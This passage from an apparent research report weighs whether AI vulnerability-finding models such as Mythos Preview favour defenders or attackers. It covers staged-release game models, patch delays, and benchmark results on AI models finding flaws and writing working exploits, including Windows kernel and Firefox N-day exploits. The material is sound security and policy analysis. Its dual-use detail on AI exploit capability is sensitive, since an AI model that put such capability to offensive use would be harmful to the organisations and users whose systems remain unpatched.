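The game also favours defenders in how it models patch installation. The industry average for fixing a flaw is 63 days, but Landolt and colleagues used that figure as the time by which every system has the patch. If installation is steady, the average system then gets the patch after about 32 days, roughly twice as fast as the data imply, and no system takes longer than 63 days. The defender can also see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. However, the game also assumes that the attacker loses nothing by attacking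 and wants only to do damage, which works against defenders because it attacks more than a real criminal would.

There is now some real-world evidence on what happens when defenders get a model first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares thirteen organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the first group's disclosed flaws within a month. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the flaws became public.

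This loosely fits the game's prediction. The number of exploited flaws did not change, and the share exploited fell because the firms with access disclosed more than twice as many flaws. Mosk's data therefore show that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, which is a weaker result than a fall in attacks. The data also show only that vendors released fixes, while in the game most of the damage comes later, when users are still installing them.

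### When a rival releases a model too

The game has only one company, and Landolt and colleagues left competition between companies for future work, so the effect of a rival has to be inferred from their rules. An attacker can use any company's model, so the window would close when the original company releases its model publicly or when a rival publicly releases an equally good one, whichever comes first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) similarly finds that a window works only if defenders finish deploying their protection before the public release and before attackers find a substitute.

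Suppose an attacker starts with Opus 4.6 and switches to a rival's equivalent of Mythos Preview on the day it becomes public. Landolt's rates then give these averages for a single flaw, leaving patch diffing aside:

| When the rival releases publicly | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|
| Same day | 7.1 |
| After 2 weeks | 7.7 |
| After 4 weeks | 8.4 |
| After 9 weeks | 9.8 |
| After 12 weeks | 10.4 |
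| Never | 11.7 |

The defender ships its patch after 10.2 weeks on average. A rival release within two weeks helps the attacker almost as much as a same-day release would. The attacker stays ahead unless the rival waits about three months.

If the rival instead offers its model only to vetted defenders, and the vetting works, the "never" row still applies to attackers, so the second release only adds defenders.

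It could still shorten the window indirectly. If customers can buy a similar model elsewhere, each week of waiting costs the first company more, and in the game a higher cost of delay leads to an earlier public release. Once a follower has released its model publicly, the first company has no security reason to keep waiting, because its restrictions now slow down only defenders.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, is a real case of a public follower. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested its ability to carry out attacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it performed at a similar level to Mythos Preview and was the second model to complete a simulated break-in at a company, on a network with no active defences. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos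 at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) noted that anyone could use GPT-5.5, and that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well when its user gave it more guidance.

If GPT-5.5 had been a full substitute, attackers would have been only about half a week slower than with a same-day release. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of Anthropic's partners had started weeks before the announcement and GPT-5.5 refused exploit requests from ordinary users.

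The two models also differed in their ability to write exploits. Mosk reports ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. The panel estimated that Mythos Preview improved most over Opus 4.6 in exploit writing. GPT-5.5 may therefore have ended the head start in finding flaws but only reduced the one in exploiting them.

If a competitor followed with an open-weight model, it would end the defenders' head start more decisively. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, and warns that no one can recall an open-weight model or keep its safeguards in place.

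### Could more powerful tools end up favouring defenders?

An older argument is more hopeful about the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled the search for zero-days in a piece of software with a fixed number of flaws, N. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so on average it is left with

A × (N − D) / N

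zero-days, where neither A nor D can be larger than N. Take ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. If each side finds two, the attacker has 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 zero-days. If each finds five, it has 2.5, the most it can get. If each finds eight, it is back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it has none.

More effort by both sides helps the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that better tools for finding flaws work like more effort by both sides. A public release of a security model more or less gives both sides such tools.

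Giving both sides the same model might also help defenders by making their discoveries overlap. The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, but two people who run the same model on the same code may well find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap favours the defender. If the overlap is complete and both sides find the same five flaws, the attacker has no zero-days, instead of the 2.5 that the formula gives.

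This conclusion seems to contradict Landolt and colleagues because the two models treat a discovery differently. For Garfinkel and Dafoe, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In Landolt's game, the defender still has to fix it. If both sides found the same flaw with Mythos Preview on the same day, the attacker would have an exploit after 3.8 weeks and the defender would ship a patch after 6.9 weeks, so finding the same flaw would not help the defender. The hopeful argument therefore depends on defenders fixing flaws and installing the fixes almost as quickly as they find them.

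The answer also depends on how many flaws are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that no one adds new ones, and they thought the long run would clearly favour defenders only if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers create them. Mozilla's results with Firefox suggest that defenders were far from doing so in early 2026. Mozilla found roughly ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, so the older model had found at most about a tenth of the flaws there. At a tenth, according to the formula, more effort on both sides helps the attacker. How many flaws remain after the 271 is unknown, so defenders may have found less than half of Firefox's flaws, or well over half.

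### Organisations that do not keep up

Better tools may eventually favour defenders, but only those who use them. Murphy and Stone are mainly concerned with "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. In the British data they cite, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

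In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the worst case is a defender that finds and fixes nothing, so D is zero and the attacker keeps every flaw it finds. If there are ten flaws and the tools can find them all, a passive defender faces ten zero-days, while an active one faces none. This gap grows as the tools get stronger.

Until recently, neglecting security was often a reasonable risk. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled people limited the number of attacks, so most poorly defended organisations escaped. With AI tools, each extra attack takes less work, so criminals might now target a council that was never worth a week of their time if a model could do the work in an hour.

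The damage can be large even when a patch exists. The 2017 WannaCry attack locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and began about two months after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. The same year, intruders used a flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building web applications, to steal the records of about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Apache had published the flaw on 6 March. Equifax's staff patched their other systems within days but missed one old application, which intruders began attacking on 13 May.

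That was 68 days after the announcement, five days after every system in Landolt's game would have been safe. Equifax had a security executive and an IT department. Years earlier, auditors had told the company to automate its patching and keep a proper list of its systems, but it had not done so.

Murphy and Stone accept that slow organisations gain something when their suppliers find and fix more flaws, but they do not think that the speed of writing fixes is the main problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says that 96.9% of the flaws it reported were fixed within its disclosure deadline, and the delay comes afterwards. When Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, was discovered in 2014, the makers of devices such as firewalls and industrial controllers had to rebuild and test their products before customers could update. This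 took weeks, and some suppliers had gone out of business and never released a fix.

AI could help with this part of the job too. A tool that kept track of every program on a company's network would probably have found the application that Equifax missed. But each company has a different mix of systems, so someone has to pay to adapt the tool to them. Murphy and Stone doubt that organisations already short of money and security staff will pay for this.

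## What do AI vulnerability-finding tools give to defenders and to attackers?

The game in *The Oracle's Gambit* used estimated probabilities that a model would find, fix or exploit a flaw. Several tests have measured these skills more directly. Most cover finding and exploiting, and only a few cover fixing, the skill defenders need most.

Finding a flaw is dual-use, meaning it helps both people who protect software and people who attack it. A report on the Postbox flaw would name the faulty routine, explain that it accepts a file's stated size without checking it, and attach a small file that sets off the leak. The two volunteers need all of this to write and test a fix, but the same report would give a criminal a good start on an attack. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation ordinarily keeps its detailed reports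 private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update slowly.

From there, defenders need a fix and attackers need a working exploit. The Postbox fix might be a single line. An exploit can take far more work because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, an example that triggers a flaw shows only that the flaw is real and reachable. Taking over Firefox usually requires a chain of exploits, because the browser runs each website inside a sandbox. Some flaws never lead to a working exploit. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that handles video for nearly every major service, but Anthropic's testers thought it would be hard to exploit.

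A tool that only finds flaws gives defenders most of the information they need, but gives attackers just the first step of an attack. If the tool also writes exploits, it gives attackers the remaining steps.

### Finding and fixing

The largest public test of finding and fixing software flaws together is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems had to run for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 real open-source projects, most of them modelled on old, known flaws. Each team got $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial AI models. A working patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, with fewer points the longer a team took.

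Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The older figures of 77% and 61% in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* were based on a count of 70 planted flaws, which the organisers later corrected to 63. Both pairs of figures pool the results of all seven teams, so they are a poor measure of any one system's performance. At the semi-final a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, they submitted patches after 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per successful task.

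The systems patched four out of five of the planted flaws they found, but did worse on real ones. The teams found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 patches, all for Java programs. They patched none of the six in C, a language still used for much of the world's operating-system code. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source. Criminals can download them too, but the systems were built to find and patch flaws, since the competition gave no points for exploits.

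Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with a much simpler setup, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The testers put the model on an isolated computer with a project's source code and, in effect, asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the software to check. To stop hundreds of copies from finding the same flaw, the testers pointed each copy at a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

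A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, but Anthropic's testers warn that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A defender or attacker searching for such a flaw should therefore budget for all thousand runs.

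Anthropic also paid security contractors to check reports before it sent them to maintainers. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. Accurate ratings help maintainers decide what to fix first. But the 198 reports covered a small part of the thousands of serious flaws that Anthropic said it had found, and in April maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of its potential finds. Outsiders could check very little, although Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased reports. Once those reports are released, the fingerprints will prove that Anthropic had written them by April, but not that they are correct.

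Mozilla's results are better evidence, because Mozilla rates the flaws itself and has to fix them. It rated 180 of its 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary activity, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of crash and generally doesn't build an exploit to check, so some of the 180 may have been useless to an attacker. In April it shipped 423 security fixes, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. These covered the 271 flaws, 41 reported by outsiders, and 111 that Mozilla's staff found with Mythos Preview, other models and older methods.

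The model was only one part of this. Mozilla had already built a harness, the software that gives code to a model, runs the tests it writes and collects the results. Mozilla first used Opus 4.6, which also found many unknown flaws, and could switch to Mythos Preview with almost no extra work. It also needed a process to remove duplicates, judge severity, and write and ship fixes. More than 100 people contributed code. Postbox's two volunteers could presumably run the same search, but they would then have to deal with everything it found.

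Mosk found no sign that Glasswing's members had become slower at fixing flaws. Software companies took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported to them, and Linux distributors still shipped fixes within a median of one day. But these measures cover only flaws that have been fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimates imply about 470 extra disclosures a month. If there is a bottleneck, it is among the flaws that have been found but not yet disclosed.

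Defenders without access to the model may also have benefited. Many companies pay outside researchers for each flaw they report. After April, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Mosk cautions that part of the drop may have started before the launch, but the researchers still seem to have moved to software that Mythos Preview had not searched.

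Mozilla also learned from the model's failures. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by one route, and Mozilla had redesigned the browser to close that route instead of fixing each flaw as it turned up. In the harness logs, Mythos Preview tried the route many times and failed. A defence like this helps without anyone having to find the next flaw first, so it is one of the few measures that a stronger model doesn't automatically weaken.

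### Writing exploits

In March 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". That gap in ability lasted about a month and was close to ideal for defenders.

Carlini and colleagues compare how well Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, all of which Mozilla had already fixed. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more cases. The tests used a version of the engine without the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to compromise a real user's browser.

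A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters a program. Anthropic graded the worst result of each run from 1, a simple crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single level 3. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate targets, all fully patched, which means the flaws it used were new.

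Both of these are Anthropic's internal tests. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported results on three benchmarks, two of which university researchers had led:

| Benchmark | Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in V8 into exploits that take over the engine | 21 of 41 | None, for every other model with the same harness |
| ExploitGym | Turn 898 known flaws into exploits, with two hours for each | 157 | 15 for Opus 4.6 |
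| SCONE-bench | Steal simulated funds from 12 smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency | All 12, worth $35 million | About $20 million for the next best model |

In all of these tests except SCONE-bench, the model is given a flaw to exploit and doesn't have to find it. ExploitBench also provides the patch. ExploitGym turned off some of the defences that real systems have, so every model probably scored higher than it would with them on. In another 69 ExploitGym tasks, Mythos Preview broke in through a different flaw from the one it was given. The benchmark doesn't count these as successes, though they would be useful to an attacker.

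ExploitGym scores from different companies are hard to compare. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17%, which is less than OpenAI reported for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Yet Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts ExploitGym among the tests that showed Mythos Preview's lead, so the two companies almost certainly ran it under different conditions.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI traced part of the belief that the two models were equal to an early version of Mythos Preview, which several testers had used and which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing members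 got in April was much stronger. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AISI, also reported a step up. Epoch AI later described OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as another very large leap over the earlier trend.

Defenders can also use a model's ability to write exploits. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms. Two Glasswing members, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noticed that the model could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them see which minor flaws to fix. But Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws without needing to know which ones an attacker could have used. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, argues that most defensive work needs reliable finding, sorting and patching far more often than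 complete exploits.

The ability to write exploits is worth much more to attackers than to defenders, because attackers can't attack without it. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a flaw that would let them take over a computer remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. The model also wrote a Linux exploit that combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine, which took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The March model had mainly sped up work that defenders were already doing, while the April model could also do work that most criminals would have had to hire someone to do.

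### How much of this was new?

Nobody seriously disputes the gain in exploit writing. The argument is about finding, where the case for a sudden leap is weaker.

Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may not explain all of the increase, because Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits, which led the organisations to search much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI could not tell how much better the new model was on a fixed budget, but concluded that its clearest advantages in finding vulnerabilities were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

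The sceptics' best example is curl, a program for moving data across the internet. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. This supports the view that earlier tools were already good at finding flaws. It may also be a small example of what Garfinkel and Dafoe expected from heavy searching, since a stronger model found very little in code that defenders had already searched with good tools. One program does not show that others will give the same result, especially as few have had as much attention as curl.

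Maintainers saw the quality of AI-generated vulnerability reports improve quickly. Until early 2026 they mostly complained about these reports, which were quick to produce and slow to check. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort blames such reports for the end of curl's bug bounty programme. Mozilla called the earlier reports "slop" and credits the improvement to both better models and better harnesses. A good harness makes the model prove its claim by running a test. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from Opus 4.6, all of them were real.

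However, all 112 were probably the easiest kind to check. Anthropic concentrated on flaws in how programs use memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. No such tool can confirm that a login page lets the wrong person in, so people will still need to read reports about that kind of flaw.

Fort set out to show that other models could make Mythos Preview's best-known discoveries. He has an obvious commercial interest, but he published the transcripts. One test used a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an attacker take over a machine remotely. Fort gave the faulty function by itself to eight small or cheap models, and all eight identified the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model worked it out in full.

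Then a reader tried one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and it reported the flaw again. Fort repeated the test with six models and three runs each. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right in every run on both the flawed and the repaired code. Three others wrongly flagged the repaired code every time. A model that labels all code vulnerable will find every flaw, so the eight out of eight result is weaker evidence than it seems. Fort wrote that the experiment did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

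Fort's second attempt, *System Over Model*, was more convincing. He built a scanner that gives a cheap model each file in a project separately, then asks the model several times whether each finding is real. Across six models, 13 of 18 runs found the FreeBSD flaw when the scanner examined the file that contained it, and 17 of 18 correctly did not flag the repaired version. He then scanned all of FreeBSD's core, about 35,000 files, with the smallest model that OpenAI sold. The scanner kept hundreds of candidates, and he and his coding assistants checked the best 30 to 40. Several were real and new, and FreeBSD's maintainer for that area confirmed at least one. Everything, including a similar scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

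Fort says the cheap scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL with a more elaborate system. He also tailored its instructions to the kinds of memory flaw that Anthropic had just publicized. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first, but a second run put that result in doubt.

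David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran the most controlled comparison. They gave three models the right file for each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, tools for reading the code, and three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts. The model they call Claude Opus 4.7 found it in 1 of 18, but the identifier in their paper belongs to an Opus model from May 2025, so this result doesn't show how well the models Anthropic was selling in spring 2026 would perform. Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, found it in none of its 18 attempts. The models usually went wrong by settling early on something else in the file that looked suspicious.

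The results look contradictory until they are set side by side:

| What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty function, cut out by hand (Fort) | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| The whole file, through the cheap scanner (Fort) | 13 of 18 runs | – |
| The whole file, with tools for reading code (David and Gervais) | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |

Kimi K2 found the FreeBSD flaw every time Fort showed it only the relevant function, but never when David and Gervais gave it the complete files, which run to nearly 3,000 lines. Much of the skill is therefore in knowing where to look. A harness can partly make up for this by having the model search all the code, but this produces more false alarms. The approach seems to work well for simple mistakes like the FreeBSD one, where the program copies data without checking its length, and badly for the OpenBSD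 flaw, which depends on subtle arithmetic.

*Code-Augur* (2026) describes a harness that used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos Preview had first reported. The search took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. The harness matters for exploits too. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), researchers gave two agent programs the same models and the same 70 tasks, and one solved 31 while the other solved 20. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a cheaper but less precise model can raise the total bill, because somebody has to check everything it reports.

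That last burden probably falls harder on defenders. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, so he can check a scanner's top few results and ignore what it missed. Postbox's volunteers have to worry about all of its flaws, including the ones the scanner missed, and they may also get many unchecked reports from strangers who ran the same scanner.

Limiting access to Mythos Preview therefore withheld much less vulnerability-finding ability from attackers than exploit-writing ability. Other models that could find vulnerabilities were already available in April, some of them open-weight. Of the models tested in May, only one other had taken over the V8 engine in ExploitBench, in 2 of the 41 cases, and it had needed a private harness. If a competitor caught up and released a model with weak safeguards, the release would matter mostly because it would spread the ability to write exploits.

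### What happened with earlier tools

Anthropic expects defenders to win in the long run, and its main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds millions of random inputs to software and watches for crashes. When fuzzers were first used on a large scale, people worried that attackers would find more flaws, and Carlini and colleagues write that attackers did. But fuzzers are now standard tools for defenders, and a project called OSS-Fuzz runs them on important open-source software. This brief history doesn't measure who benefited more, but an advantage for defenders is plausible because the people who write a program can fuzz each new version before anyone else sees it.

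Mozilla makes a similar argument in *The zero-days are numbered*. Until now, some flaws were too subtle for machines to find, and a skilled person needed months to find them. This favored attackers, who need only one flaw. If machines can find everything that people can, defenders can find these flaws easily too. Mozilla had not seen Mythos Preview find any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it reasons that the number of flaws is finite because people designed Firefox to be understandable. It acknowledges, however, that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to follow.

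Comparing AI tools to fuzzers works fairly well for finding vulnerabilities. OSS-Fuzz helps defenders because someone devotes significant resources to it, and small projects will need somebody to fund AI vulnerability finding in the same way. The comparison works poorly for exploit writing, because a fuzzer outputs only a crash, and a person still has to work out what use the crash might be.

Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made exploits, is a closer match for that half. Security testers use it to check their own systems, and criminals can use it to attack other people's. None of the research discussed here isolates Metasploit's effect on attack rates, but several studies compare the flaws that have published exploit code with the flaws that attackers use.

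Many flaws with published exploit code have no recorded attacks. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) counted 8,122 flaws with published example code, in a database that draws partly on Metasploit, but only 1,277 that the security company Symantec had recorded in attacks. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) found that attackers used 921, or 3.7%, of the 25,159 flaws published between 2016 and 2018. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites work by the security researchers Allodi and Massacci, who concluded that published example code is a poor predictor of attacks. Mosk found public exploit code for 4.6% of the flaws that Glasswing's members disclosed between January 2024 and March 2026, and attacks on 2.4%. He also notes that many attacks use unpublished code.

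Other evidence suggests that publication does help attackers. Mosk cites older research in which disclosure and the release of a patch both raised attacks in the short run, and one study in which attacks on a flaw grew by several orders of magnitude after it became public. The link is strongest in criminal markets. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) reports that, among flaws with exploits traded on these markets, attackers used 93% of the critical ones and 62% of the rest. Sellers pick flaws that their customers want, so the trade did not cause all of those attacks.

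These findings are consistent if publication mostly increases attacks on the few flaws that criminals already care about. It is harder to explain why they ignore the others. If those flaws are not worth attacking, perhaps because too few people run the software, then a model that writes exploits on demand will change little. But a lot of published code is only a demonstration, which crashes a program or works one time in five. Criminals may have ignored those flaws because turning a demonstration into a dependable exploit took more skill than the attack was worth. In that case, the old, reassuring numbers reflect the shortage of skilled people that Murphy and Stone describe, and models now supply that skill.

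The studies cannot separate the two explanations, because they date from before models could do this work. ExploitBench includes one suggestive case, a V8 flaw from 2023 for which the published exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using a method that one of the benchmark's creators had once discussed with the writer of a published exploit and dismissed as too complicated.

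## Can defenders install fixes before attackers use them?

Postbox's volunteers released their fix on 1 April, and the clinic installed it in June. For those two months the clinic was safe only as long as nobody turned the fix into a working exploit, which used to take a specialist weeks. Google's security firm Mandiant studied 25 N-days in 2020, and 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of that delay is left when an AI model writes the exploit.

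### From a fix to an exploit

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic started with Firefox because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates by itself and needs only a restart to install them. They picked 18 fixes to the JavaScript engine, Firefox's counterpart to V8. They gave each model the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but not internet access or Mozilla's private bug report. The model first had to crash the old copy without crashing the new one, to show that it had found the flaw the fix closes. It then had to write an exploit that read a secret file the engine should not be able to reach.

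Windows was harder, because Microsoft publishes only compiled code. Xiao and colleagues used 21 fixes that Microsoft released in January and February 2026 for the kernel, the core of the operating system. An exploit had to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Each model got three attempts at every flaw. The table compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was selling to the public at the time.

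| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash only the unpatched copy (18 fixes) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: crash the unpatched system (21 fixes) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: full control of the machine | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla adds fixes to its public source code before shipping them to users, and for these 18 flaws the median gap was 19 days. The quickest exploit would have been ready 18 days before the patched browser came out. Even people who update Firefox immediately would have been exposed for those 18 days, and only Mozilla could have shortened that period.

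The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues compare the time taken to write them with the schedule of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that rolls updates out across an organisation's computers in stages. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the computers and forces a restart on day 11. They estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of the computers received the update. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14, and it took full control through one rated unlikely to be exploited. A company that uses such ratings to decide which patches can wait would have delayed the fix for that flaw.

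None of these exploits is a complete attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the browser's engine without its sandbox, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the computer. Real attackers also have to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The times are for the fastest of three attempts, and the Windows times exclude about two hours of preparing files.

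Anthropic tested its own models, with their safeguards off, and it has a commercial interest in people believing that Mythos Preview is powerful. The grading looks careful. A Firefox exploit counted only if it failed on the patched copy, and the graders re-ran each Windows exploit on a fresh machine. But Xiao and colleagues write that one person with no special expertise could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. Their results don't show this, because Mythos Preview turned fewer than half of the patches in each test into working exploits, and it used a setup that Anthropic's engineers had built.

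The study still weakens the case for coordinated disclosure, which is how the industry handles flaws. According to Landolt and colleagues, coordinated disclosure works when attackers don't already know the flaw, the maintainers patch it before someone else finds it, and turning the patch into an exploit takes long enough for users to install the patch. Most users need more than hours to do that. The June results are also already dated because they predate GPT-6 Cyber.

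### How fast do attackers and companies move?

Published estimates of how long attackers take to exploit a flaw range from minus seven days to 80 days, mostly because they measure from different starting points and include different flaws.

The negative figure is Mandiant's estimated mean time to exploit in 2025, from Kutscher (2026), *M-Trends 2026*. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The time is measured from the patch's release, so an attack before the patch counts as a negative number of days. A few very early attacks can pull the mean below zero even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and two others 10 and 15 days after theirs, the mean is about minus 12 days. Mandiant's figure therefore doesn't show what share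 of attacks faster patching would have stopped. The mean had also turned negative before models like Mythos Preview existed, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not think AI directly caused the breaches of 2025.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws that attackers were newly known to have used in the first half of 2026, based on evidence that Garrity's company, VulnCheck, gathers from many sources. For 23.4% of them, the evidence dated from on or before the day the flaw's entry appeared in the public catalogue, down from about 29% in 2025. This share is the best available estimate of how often attackers use a flaw before it becomes public, but it is probably a little too high. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws become public before they get an entry (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026).

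VulnCheck's median time from catalogue entry to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. This includes old flaws that attackers began exploiting months or years later, which lengthens the median. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports a median of 5.0 days, down from 8.5, until a flaw appears on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. That list is much shorter than VulnCheck's, with 245 additions in 2025, and probably has a higher share of flaws that attackers exploit quickly and widely.

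Companies patch far more slowly than that. The 2026 edition of the annual data breach study by Verizon, a telecoms company, covers more than 13,000 organisations. They had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median must leave out the flaws that organisations never finished fixing, which are the majority, so it understates the typical delay. CyberScoop reports that the typical organisation also had more of these flaws to deal with than the year before. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders who work harder than ever and still fall behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied more than a billion repair records for the study. All of this data is older than the surge in AI-found flaws.

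How long a fix takes also depends on the industry. Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026) gives the average time for 14 industries, from the day Edgescan detects a flaw on a customer's system to the day it confirms the fix. Software companies are the fastest, at 53 days in the text and 55 in the chart, and construction companies are the slowest, at 123. The other twelve industries average between about 57 and 110 days. Landolt and colleagues took their 63 days from an Edgescan figure for the software industry, so everyone in their game patches at roughly the speed of the fastest industry. If they had used construction's 123 days, the last systems would get the patch after about 18 weeks instead of nine.

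Edgescan's averages also understate how long companies take to fix flaws, because they leave out flaws that remain unfixed. Large firms still had 37% of a year's flaws open. Customers took an average of 134 days to fix flaws that a standard forecasting system rated more than 70% likely to be exploited, compared with 55 days for serious flaws in web applications generally. Edgescan attributes this to companies choosing what to fix by severity rather than by likelihood of attack.

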